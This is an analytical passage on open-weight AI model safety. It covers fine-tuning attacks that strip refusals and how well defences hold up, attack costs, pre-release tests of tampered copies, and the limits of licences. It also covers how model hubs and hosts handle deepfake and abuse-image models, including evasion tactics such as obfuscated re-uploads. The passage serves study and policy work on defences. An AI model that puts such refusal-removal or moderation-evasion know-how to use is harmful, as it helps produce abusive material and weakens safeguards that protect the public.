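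Defences have done much better in their developers' tests than in outside tests. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps. A step usually covers several examples, so the different units explain part of the gap. Other estimates are lower. Casper spoke in his talk of a few dozen steps and "maybe a couple hundred at best", and the UK AI Security Institute wrote that a few dozen examples could undo current methods within minutes.

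In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest outside test so far. They subjected 21 open models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, because an attacker needs only one setting that works. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, an attack could seem to succeed by producing a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to help.

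Every model failed, each with a worst score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. A defence called TAR, which rehearses attacks as described above, lowered the worst score of one Llama model by 0.12. But TAR also lowered that model's score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked it, so few customers would choose it over an unprotected model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

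Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full range of attacks. They searched for better settings for two of the defences, but strong attacks still produced scores of 0.82 or more. Better settings might have helped the other five. They tested mostly small models, though early results for models with 32 and 70 billion weights were similar. They covered only defences that preserve refusals, so the failures aren't evidence against data filtering.

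The same study also tested a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the resulting score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A company might create similar conditions by accident, for example by fine-tuning a model on customer messages, some of them abusive. Defences that a determined attacker can defeat may therefore still be worth adding if they don't reduce the model's ability too much.

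*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) aims to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training, while leaving its normal abilities intact. This is a more ambitious goal than preserving refusals. Given how earlier defences fared, a developer should wait for outside tests before relying on the method.

### What an attack costs

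Thousands of training steps are cheap to run, so resisting that many is weaker protection than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for about 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour, that would cost about $136. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $13,600.

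| Steps | Cost for 6.9 billion weights | Cost for 690 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.36 | $136 |
| 1,000 | $13.60 | $1,360 |
| 10,000 | $136 | $13,600 |

If a new defence raised a small model's resistance from 100 steps to 3,000, the attacker's cost would rise from about $1 to about $41. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues write that anyone able to carry out 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for more. Cost is a serious obstacle mainly for the largest models, where it would deter an individual more than an organised gang.

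Published costs for removing refusals are also low. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Gomes cites a case that cost less than $0.20, but it involved a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. Gomes concludes that limiting open models does not fix the more basic weakness, because many closed models can also be fine-tuned.

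That is a fair criticism of closed developers, but they can act on the problem in ways that the developer of an open model can't. A provider can inspect the training examples, refuse suspicious ones, close the customer's account and withdraw the altered model. These measures aren't reliable, because researchers have got harmful examples past such checks.

The training material for an attack may be harder to obtain than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. They think collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, although nobody has established how much an attack would need.

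The best argument for filtering training data instead of relying on refusals is that filtering is harder to undo. An attacker needs only a small set of examples to remove refusals, because the knowledge is still in the model. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find it and organise it for training, and someone who can do that already has much of the expertise the model was supposed to supply. The advantage is smaller where published papers contain most of the missing knowledge, and it ends once one capable group shares its training material or its altered model.

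### Testing an altered copy before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering with a model can still test what tampering would produce. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a maliciously fine-tuned copy of any model before publishing its weights, and would also assess compressed and merged versions.

OpenAI carried out such tests on gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical experts, specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They made one copy that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train further copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

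The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than an open DeepSeek model with web access.

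OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available from open models. It fine-tuned only its own model for harm, so the scores of the rival open models probably understate what an attacker could get from them, which supports the conclusion that any addition is small. But most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to publish. SecureBio's involvement reduces the concern about OpenAI's self-interest but doesn't remove it.

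Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In a March 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The clearest later case is the American start-up Thinking Machines, whose *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) described fine-tuning versions of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models to see what they would do if their refusals did not last. The paper stated that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open model. Outside organisations, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, also tested the models. FAR.AI tested them for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that a model might deceive or sabotage its users. The outside testers did not find abilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open models.

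The practice of the leading Chinese companies matters more. As of summer 2026, Z.ai, which helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek's policy of testing models without its online filters is useful, but a weaker test than fine-tuning a copy for harm, because the refusals trained into the weights remain. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, calls for developers to check, before releasing a model openly, how well its safeguards resist removal.

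Testing a model against a simulated well-funded attacker may cost over $1 million, which OpenAI can afford but a university usually can't. A cheaper test that only removes the refusals would still show what the model already knows. That is probably enough for a small model with little dangerous knowledge, but the developer of a model close to a danger threshold also needs to know how much more somebody could teach it.

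Even an expensive test can go out of date. For example, testers would have had to anticipate the further training that produced GLM-5.3 to learn what GLM-5.2's published weights could become. A wide safety margin allows for some later advances in training, and a developer can repeat the test on its old models as methods improve. If a later test goes badly, the developer can at least warn the people who need to prepare.

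## Whether licences and use policies bind downstream users

A developer that can't prevent people from altering its model can still forbid misuse in its licence or use policy. Companies have presented such terms to governments as a safeguard. When NTIA asked in 2024 how open models might affect fields such as health care and criminal justice, Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Henderson and Lemley (2024) quote that answer in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and doubt that courts would enforce such terms.

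### Three documents and what each can do

A model card only gives information. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), for example, lists the author, release date and licence of an open model with 30 billion weights. A developer can use such a card to warn a hospital that nobody has tested the model on medical questions, but the warning doesn't oblige the hospital to do anything.

Some developers make their acceptable use policy part of the licence. Others only post it on a website, and a policy posted that way does little to bind downstream users.

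A licence gives people permission to copy, change and pass on the model, usually on conditions. Someone who breaks a condition can lose that permission, so a developer that wants its use policy to have legal force makes compliance with it a condition of the licence.

### What the licences permit and forbid

All the licences in this table let people download, run, change and redistribute a model.

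| Licence | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer, most Qwen models | Keep the notices; a user who sues over patents in the model loses permission to use them |
| Llama community licence | Llama 4 | Follow Meta's use policy and give credit to Llama; the largest companies need separate permission |
| Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) | BLOOM, Stable Diffusion | Avoid the listed uses, and pass the same restrictions on |

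MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive software licences that long predate large language models. Neither restricts what people use the software for.

Meta's own licence for Llama, the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, include an attribution notice and follow the use policy. The policy for Llama 4, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids people to connect the model to tools "designed to generate unlawful content". Meta also withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Europeans may use products that contain these models, but a European hospital, for example, has no licence to run one itself.

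The Responsible AI Licences go further in listing forbidden uses. Henderson and Lemley quote one for the image generator Stable Diffusion that forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A later Stable Diffusion licence forbids using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the research collaboration BigScience, came with bans on surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

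Some of these terms are easy to apply but too broad. The ban on medical advice would stop a careful hospital as well as an unqualified adviser. Others concern real harms but are very open to interpretation. People often disagree, for example, about what counts as disparagement.

### What comes with the 500 most popular models

In a survey of Hugging Face's 500 most-downloaded models, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% referred to a use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63).

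The share of models with a use policy depends heavily on how Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample, is counted. Alibaba has a use policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is whether use policies are legally binding, because a user could read everything that comes with a Qwen model without learning that the policy exists.

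The sample shows what people download, which may differ from what they misuse. Many of the altered models that people would seek out for misuse are probably too obscure to make the top 500.

Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for keywords on twelve kinds of risk, but these results are much less informative. They found words on information security in 288 cards, and words on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256. The keyword lists for both risks include "capabilities", so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count as covering both. The list for environmental damage includes "environment", which programmers also use for the software setup a model needs. None of the lists includes "jailbreak", so the word would not count even if a developer described its jailbreak tests at length.

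Even a perfect keyword count couldn't establish whether a developer had tested anything. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards contain only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how or when it fails. Their figures for licences and use policies are more reliable, because checking whether a card names a licence is easier than checking whether it discusses a risk.

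### Whether anyone owns the weights

Open-source licences rely on copyright. A programmer who writes software owns the copyright in it, so others need permission to copy it, and the licence gives that permission on conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions is copying without permission and can be sued for infringement. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for a free software licence in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. But if nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and breaking the licence's conditions isn't copyright infringement.

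Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably not protected by copyright in the United States. American copyright requires a human author, and the training process, not a person, sets the value of each weight. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer who chooses the data and the training method is in a similar position. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation.

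The best argument that copyright covers model weights is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long series of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. But most developers collect whatever they can find on the internet and filter it automatically, which may not be creative enough to qualify.

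EU law offers another possibility, a special right that protects a large investment in a database even if the result isn't creative. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) argue in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* that this right could cover weights, including those of fine-tuned models. It generally protects only database makers based in the EU, so it would help Mistral more than Meta or Alibaba. The argument is also awkward for developers because it relies on weights being a compressed copy of the training data or a work derived from it, which is close to what authors and publishers who are suing AI companies claim.

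Whether licences and use policies bind downstream users remains an open question. According to *Licensing Machine Learning models* in The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, many organisations take a "calculated risk" and act as if copyright covers models.

### Whether the user agreed to the terms

If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a developer may have to rely on contract law. Schoenherr, an Austrian law firm, points out that enforcement may then depend solely on whether the user has a contract with the model's provider.

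A developer can create a contract by making people accept its terms before they download the model. If it only links to a policy from a web page, it has a much weaker case, because American courts are generally reluctant to enforce linked terms that a user had no clear notice of. In 2014, an appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms that the bookseller had placed behind a link on its website.

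Even a proper agreement binds only the person who accepted it. Suppose a volunteer accepts Meta's terms, compresses a Llama model and uploads it to another site without the licence. A fraudster who downloads that copy has made no contract with Meta. Meta might have a claim against the volunteer, but that wouldn't stop the fraudster. Henderson and Lemley write that researchers regularly re-upload other people's models under different licences, even when they shouldn't. The Responsible AI Licences are meant to solve this by requiring each person to impose the same restrictions on the next, but if one person ignores the requirement, later recipients may not be bound.

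American developers face a further obstacle called preemption. Copyright is federal law, while contracts fall under state law, and some courts reject contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training competing models are especially vulnerable, because they restrict the copying of material that nobody owns. Bans on impersonation or malicious code have a better chance, because they protect people from harms other than copying. The terms that matter most for safety are therefore among the easier ones to defend, provided the developer can show that a contract existed. It might still struggle to prove its own losses, since the main victim of a fraud is somebody else.

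### When a permissive licence overrides a use policy

Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate policy that prohibits some uses. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail over the policy. The licence gives everyone broad permission to use the work, and its complete list of conditions for passing the work on doesn't include obeying a separate use policy. A user accused of breaking the policy could reply that Alibaba had already given permission. That permission is also irrevocable, so Alibaba couldn't easily add restrictions to a version it had already released.

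Businesses can easily misread such a combination. *Meta AI*, a page on the website of the hosting company Baseten, describes Muse Glimmer as available under Apache 2.0 "subject to its terms and usage policy". But Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, calls the licence "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). If Meta has a separate policy for the model, that policy would have the same problem as Alibaba's.

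Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models. It would refer to models and outputs instead of source code, cover rights besides copyright, attach a use policy, and settle whether people may train other models on the outputs. These changes would remove the contradiction between licence and policy, and companies would know which rules they were accepting. They would do little to bind someone who receives a copy without the licence and never agrees to its terms.

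### A distilled model with two sets of terms

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, comes with both DeepSeek's MIT licence and Meta's terms for the Llama model it is based on.

If a Brazilian software firm fine-tunes a DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama for a tutoring service and publishes its version, DeepSeek requires only that the firm keep the MIT licence notice. But DeepSeek can license only its own rights, and Meta trained the underlying model. If Meta's terms are valid, the firm must also follow Meta's use policy, include the Llama attribution notice and begin its model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek put "Llama" near the end of its own model's name, which seems to break that rule if read literally. The firm could avoid Meta's conditions by choosing one of the versions DeepSeek built on Qwen.

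It isn't clear that Meta could enforce any of this against the Brazilian firm, which downloaded the files from DeepSeek and may never have accepted Meta's licence. To do so, Meta would probably need a copyright in the weights. It would have a better contract claim against DeepSeek, if DeepSeek accepted the licence when it obtained Llama.

The training on R1's answers raises the separate question of whether a model inherits the terms of the model it learned from. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, writes that copyright law doesn't clearly treat distillation as creating a derivative work. The question matters little here because DeepSeek also published R1 under the MIT licence. It would matter more if the training data had come from a model whose developer forbids such training.

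Sometimes the distributor's terms are stricter than the developer's. NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer through a trial service with its own terms and applies its Open Model Agreement to the model, although the base model is licensed under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's customers must follow NVIDIA's rules, but anyone else can download the model from Meta's page and use it under Apache 2.0 alone.

Terms also get lost as people pass models on. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, who found that 95.8% of the models labelled "permissive" on Hugging Face lacked the licence text that those licences require. The model's attribution notice reached the finished application in only 5.75% of cases. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting DeepSeek's MIT licence file, according to Recording Law's *AI Model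 Licensing*. If companies lose or remove notices that are so easy to keep, they are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses more reliably.

### Whether developers enforce their terms

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. Yet many people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licences almost universally prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models for this purpose, but the case relied on California law rather than a licence.

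After the first LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted them. It eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

The closest known case of a developer enforcing its terms against a downstream user came in May 2026, when a representative of Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, a small group that alters open models so they refuse fewer requests. The project then removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controls, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

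This shows that a letter alone can get models taken down, at least when the recipient is a small project that could hardly afford a lawsuit. It doesn't establish that the use policy is binding, because no court tested the claims. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that the full legal claims are not public, so Meta may have relied on copyright, its naming rule or something else.

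A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a much stronger position to enforce its terms. xAI has sued a man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* and Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* describe it as probably the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over what its system produced. xAI can keep records of what people ask Grok to do, and can point to terms that apply to its users. If the man had run an open model at home, its developer would have had no such records and perhaps no contract with him. The developer would probably have learned of the misuse only after the police, a victim or a journalist discovered it.

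Some lawmakers rely on licences. Under the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, developers must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking a licence doesn't delete a downloaded model, so revocation works only if the licensee stops using the model or somebody takes legal action.

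Licences have most influence over companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the American law firm Cooley advises businesses to check whether a licence permits their intended use and to trace the licensing history of any model that someone else has modified. A bank that follows this advice may reject a model because of one unclear term, but someone already willing to commit fraud has little reason to worry about breaking a licence.

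### The objection from open source

Supporters of open source object that a model with forbidden uses doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Programmers can combine open-source components from many authors because they don't have to ask each author what the finished product may do. If every author added a list of forbidden uses, a firm combining their work would have to obey every list. Some combinations would be impossible, because copyleft licences, which require people to share derived works on the same terms, do not allow extra restrictions. A developer who uses a restrictive licence may also lose the EU's legal exemption for open-source models.

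Defenders of the Responsible AI Licences reply that a restricted release can be better than no release. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* credits these licences with making BLOOM's publication possible, and argues that bans on harmful uses serve the public interest. It also notes that there is no settled view of how open-source principles, developed for code, should apply to weights.

The reply is convincing when a developer would otherwise keep its model closed, and calling such a model "open-weight" avoids misleading anyone. The reply is less convincing as an argument about safety, because the restrictions mostly affect people who obey them. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, since a law applies to everyone, including people who never saw the licence.

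Meta's licensing has become less restrictive. It released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and Willison's *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) described its "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for private uses such as analysing documents on a person's own machine, where Meta could hardly have checked whether anyone was following a use policy.

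Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical but still think a clear policy is useful. It can give honest developers a shared standard and a model hub a published reason to remove a model that people repeatedly misuse. A hub can enforce its own rules without first proving that anyone owns the weights.

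## What model hubs and hosting companies can stop

Model hubs can remove files from their own servers, and hosting companies can refuse to run a model. But neither can control a copy that somebody has already downloaded, so their rules affect only misuse that involves their services.

### What each of them controls

| Who | Power | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Upload rules | Tell users what they may not publish | Uploaders can hide a model's purpose |
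| Hub | Gated downloads | Make people identify themselves or ask permission | One approved person can pass the file on |
| Hub | Labels | Warn users about adult or risky models | Somebody has to notice the model first |
| Hub | Search ranking | Makes a model harder to find | Direct links still work |
| Hub | Removal | Ends downloads from that site | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Hosting company | Customer checks | Connect an account to a real person or firm | Honest customers lose some privacy |
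| Hosting company | Filters | Screen requests and results | Miss some misuse and block some harmless work |
| Hosting company | Monitoring | Reveals suspicious patterns across many requests | The company has to look at customers' data |
| Hosting company | Refusal of service | Closes an account or takes a model offline | The customer can go to another host |

A hosting company's filters are much harder to avoid than a developer's, because they run on machines the user doesn't control. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models, across eight hubs, that their makers advertised for uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. Of these, 1,141 were complete models and the rest were adapters, small add-on files that change what a larger model does. Only 45 of the complete models came with a standard safety filter, and eight of those included instructions for switching it off, but a hosting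 company could put the filter back.

It may also choose not to. Wang and colleagues found one company offering 3,928 of these models ready to use, though nobody outside the company knows how often customers ran them. A host can also know about misuse and continue. OctoML used to generate images on Amazon's servers for Civitai, a large hub for image models. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that OctoML executives had said some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML first introduced new restrictions and then, within days of the investigation, ended the relationship.

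### Misuse that passes through neither

Someone who already has a model and a suitable computer needs no hub or host. Adapters are especially hard to control because they are small enough to send in a private message. Hubs' rules also have no force on dark web forums. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, describes one such forum in *Harm without limits* (2026). In December 2025 the forum offered 202 models, including some that imitated known victims of abuse.

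How much hubs and hosts can do depends on the skill of the people misusing the models. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, by analysing 282,154 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit. On 4chan, people exchanged technical advice and model files, including 156 adapters that imitated 141 female celebrities. Reddit had more advertising for commercial "nudification" services, which make a fake nude from an ordinary photo, and users linked to 54 of them.

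Customers of those services depend on somebody else's computers, so hosting companies, payment companies and the EU's new ban on nudification apps can restrict their access. The more technical users on 4chan can still run models on their own machines.

### Deepfake models before the bans

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models published to imitate real people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. About 80% were adapters, which people could make at home from a few photographs. Uploaders had tagged 6,883 of the models "female" and 99 "male".

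Some of the targets were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 uploaders. One had published 975 of them, but nearly half had published only one each, so banning the busiest accounts would have removed many models without ending the supply.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, leaving out models with few downloads. They judged that 1,884 of the 10,191 models on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face. About 96% of these imitated women.

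For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so their counts show how many models could imitate somebody, but not how many people used them to make sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. But Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

That rule applied only to the sample pictures on the site, so a model could stay up if its samples were decent, whatever else it could produce. Civitai's rule against photorealistic depictions of minors was stricter, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to break it. Civitai had also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse imagery. This suggests that a hub can keep a category of model off its site if it has a clear rule and checks uploads. The success may have been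 partial, though, because Wang and colleagues later placed 1,105 models across the eight hubs under sexual content involving minors, a category that was not limited to realistic images.

### Abuse imagery of children

The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). If the second half of 2026 is like the first, the year's total will be 2.8 times that of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

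AI-generated abuse videos have increased even faster. IWF analysts identified 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 the year before, and classed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

These are counts of what analysts found, so a change in where or how hard they looked would affect them. They also don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones. Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material. But closed services can also produce it on a large scale. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that people used xAI's Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. xAI could have stopped this at any moment, which the maker of an adapter can't do once people have downloaded it.

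### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai tightened its rules twice in spring 2025, both times under pressure from card payment processors. In April it banned several kinds of extreme content. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

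This didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor, which cut the site off in May. From May 23, users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's own currency, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. The same month, Civitai announced that it would ban all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the company attributed the ban to payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

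Hawkins and colleagues estimate that users had tipped the makers of the deepfake models only about $1,500 in total, a very small part of the money at stake. Pressure from payment companies worked because Civitai needed card payments for the rest of its business. Many of its users moved to another hub, Tensor.Art, which announced restrictions in July 2025 for the same reason. But payment companies can't put this pressure on volunteers who share files for free.

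Payment processors had also been slow to apply their own rules. 404 Media reported that Stripe, a large processor, did business with Civitai even though Stripe's policy excluded adult services.

### Where the removed models went

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich recorded at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai deleted after the May announcement. That number fits the earlier count, since users were uploading almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month at the end of 2024. At that rate, the total would have reached about 46,000 by May, and some models of real people probably lacked the tag.

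Volunteers had begun copying Civitai's models of real people before the site removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face by July. The uploaders gave them meaningless names so that a search for a celebrity would not find them, and a separate website listed which person each file was for. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. It left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

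Hugging Face's rules may not have been clear enough. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all of these models. 404 Media found no rule that explicitly forbade models of real people, only one against sexual content made without consent. If moderators read the policy as 404 Media did, they would have needed evidence that a model was meant for making such content, and its uploader had deliberately hidden that purpose.

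About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one large hub within two months, and others may have reappeared without being found. A single copy is enough for people who know where to look, but someone who used to search Civitai for an actress's name would now have to find the archive first.

Wang and colleagues studied an archive site that publishes no content policy and mostly points to files stored elsewhere. The archive listed 8,318 of the models in their sample, including 997 that had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. The proportion was much higher among models that deepfake makers were sharing. Cui and colleagues found that the original site had deleted 63% of the models shared on 4chan through one archive, but people could still download them.

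Wang and colleagues also describe a mass migration from Civitai to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. But the models seem to have been copied rather than moved, because makers kept publishing on Civitai at almost the same rate. Among the kinds of models in the study, 451 new ones appeared there in April and 446 in May. When a hub announces a ban in advance, archivists have time to save everything.

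Many of the archived files were on Hugging Face, which could do much more about them. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to only 424 accounts. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files, and software can easily detect that kind of duplication. Four-fifths of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, and few carried Hugging Face's adult-content label. Because the company relies heavily on users to report bad models, a file with no description may go unnoticed for a long time.

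### Tracing a model to its source

Hubs could look for banned models themselves instead of waiting for reports. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, even if their names differ. Civitai already used hashes to identify its models, and 404 Media used the Zurich researchers' list of these hashes to find the copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have compared every new upload with the same list. Wang and colleagues want hubs to share hashes of banned models and tell each other about removals. However, hashes match only exact copies, so hubs need other methods to find altered models.

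One method is a watermark, a hidden mark that the developer puts into the weights before release. Suppose a model's weights typically differ from zero by about 1, and the developer adds or subtracts 0.01 from each of a million weights according to a secret list of plus and minus signs. To check a suspicious model, the developer multiplies each weight by its sign on the list and adds up the results. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel, leaving a total usually within a few thousand of zero. The mark adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, about ten times the normal variation, although each weight has barely changed. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so much of the mark can survive.

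Another way to watermark a model is to train it to give an unusual response to a secret input. Casper and colleagues note that developers still struggle to make marks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove. Developers also can't add a mark to copies that people already have.

Statistical tests can check whether two models share an ancestor, even if no identifying mark was put in the weights. Training starts from random weights, so the weights of two separately trained models should be no more alike than chance would produce. If a tester compares a million pairs of unrelated weights, their correlation (a measure of similarity from −1 to 1) should be within a few thousandths of zero. A model and its fine-tuned copy would usually score close to 1. The test gives the probability that two unrelated models would be at least as similar as the pair being tested.

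Researchers have also reconstructed family trees of models from their weights. The basic method is to measure how far apart each pair of models' weights are and connect the closest models. Distance alone can't show which of two models came first, so researchers need another clue, such as the way weights tend to change during training. Merged models are harder to place because they have more than one parent.

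Casper and colleagues describe these tools without giving error rates, which a hub would need before it removed anything automatically. Even a test that wrongly connects two unrelated models only once in 10,000 comparisons would produce about 300 false matches when checking one new upload against 3 million models. Building a complete family tree of 3 million models would also take about 4.5 trillion comparisons, unless the hub first sorted them by size and design.

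The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to using these tools is probably the work of building them into hubs. People can get around the tools with some effort, it says, but they could still be useful, like fingerprints in a criminal investigation. They would also do little to help hubs deal with deepfake models. About 95% of the models Wang and colleagues found were adapters, which contain none of the original model's weights to compare, and 92% of all the models already named their base model. A moderator also can't tell whether an adapter imitates a real person just by knowing that it was made for Stable Diffusion.

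Ancestry tests would be more useful for language models, where a company may hide which model it started from or a developer may want to trace altered versions of its model.

### Private companies as judges

Hubs and payment companies make these decisions without a court, and sometimes inconsistently. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited a ban on political uses in another piece of software and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation, both of which would also have applied to the Biden models.

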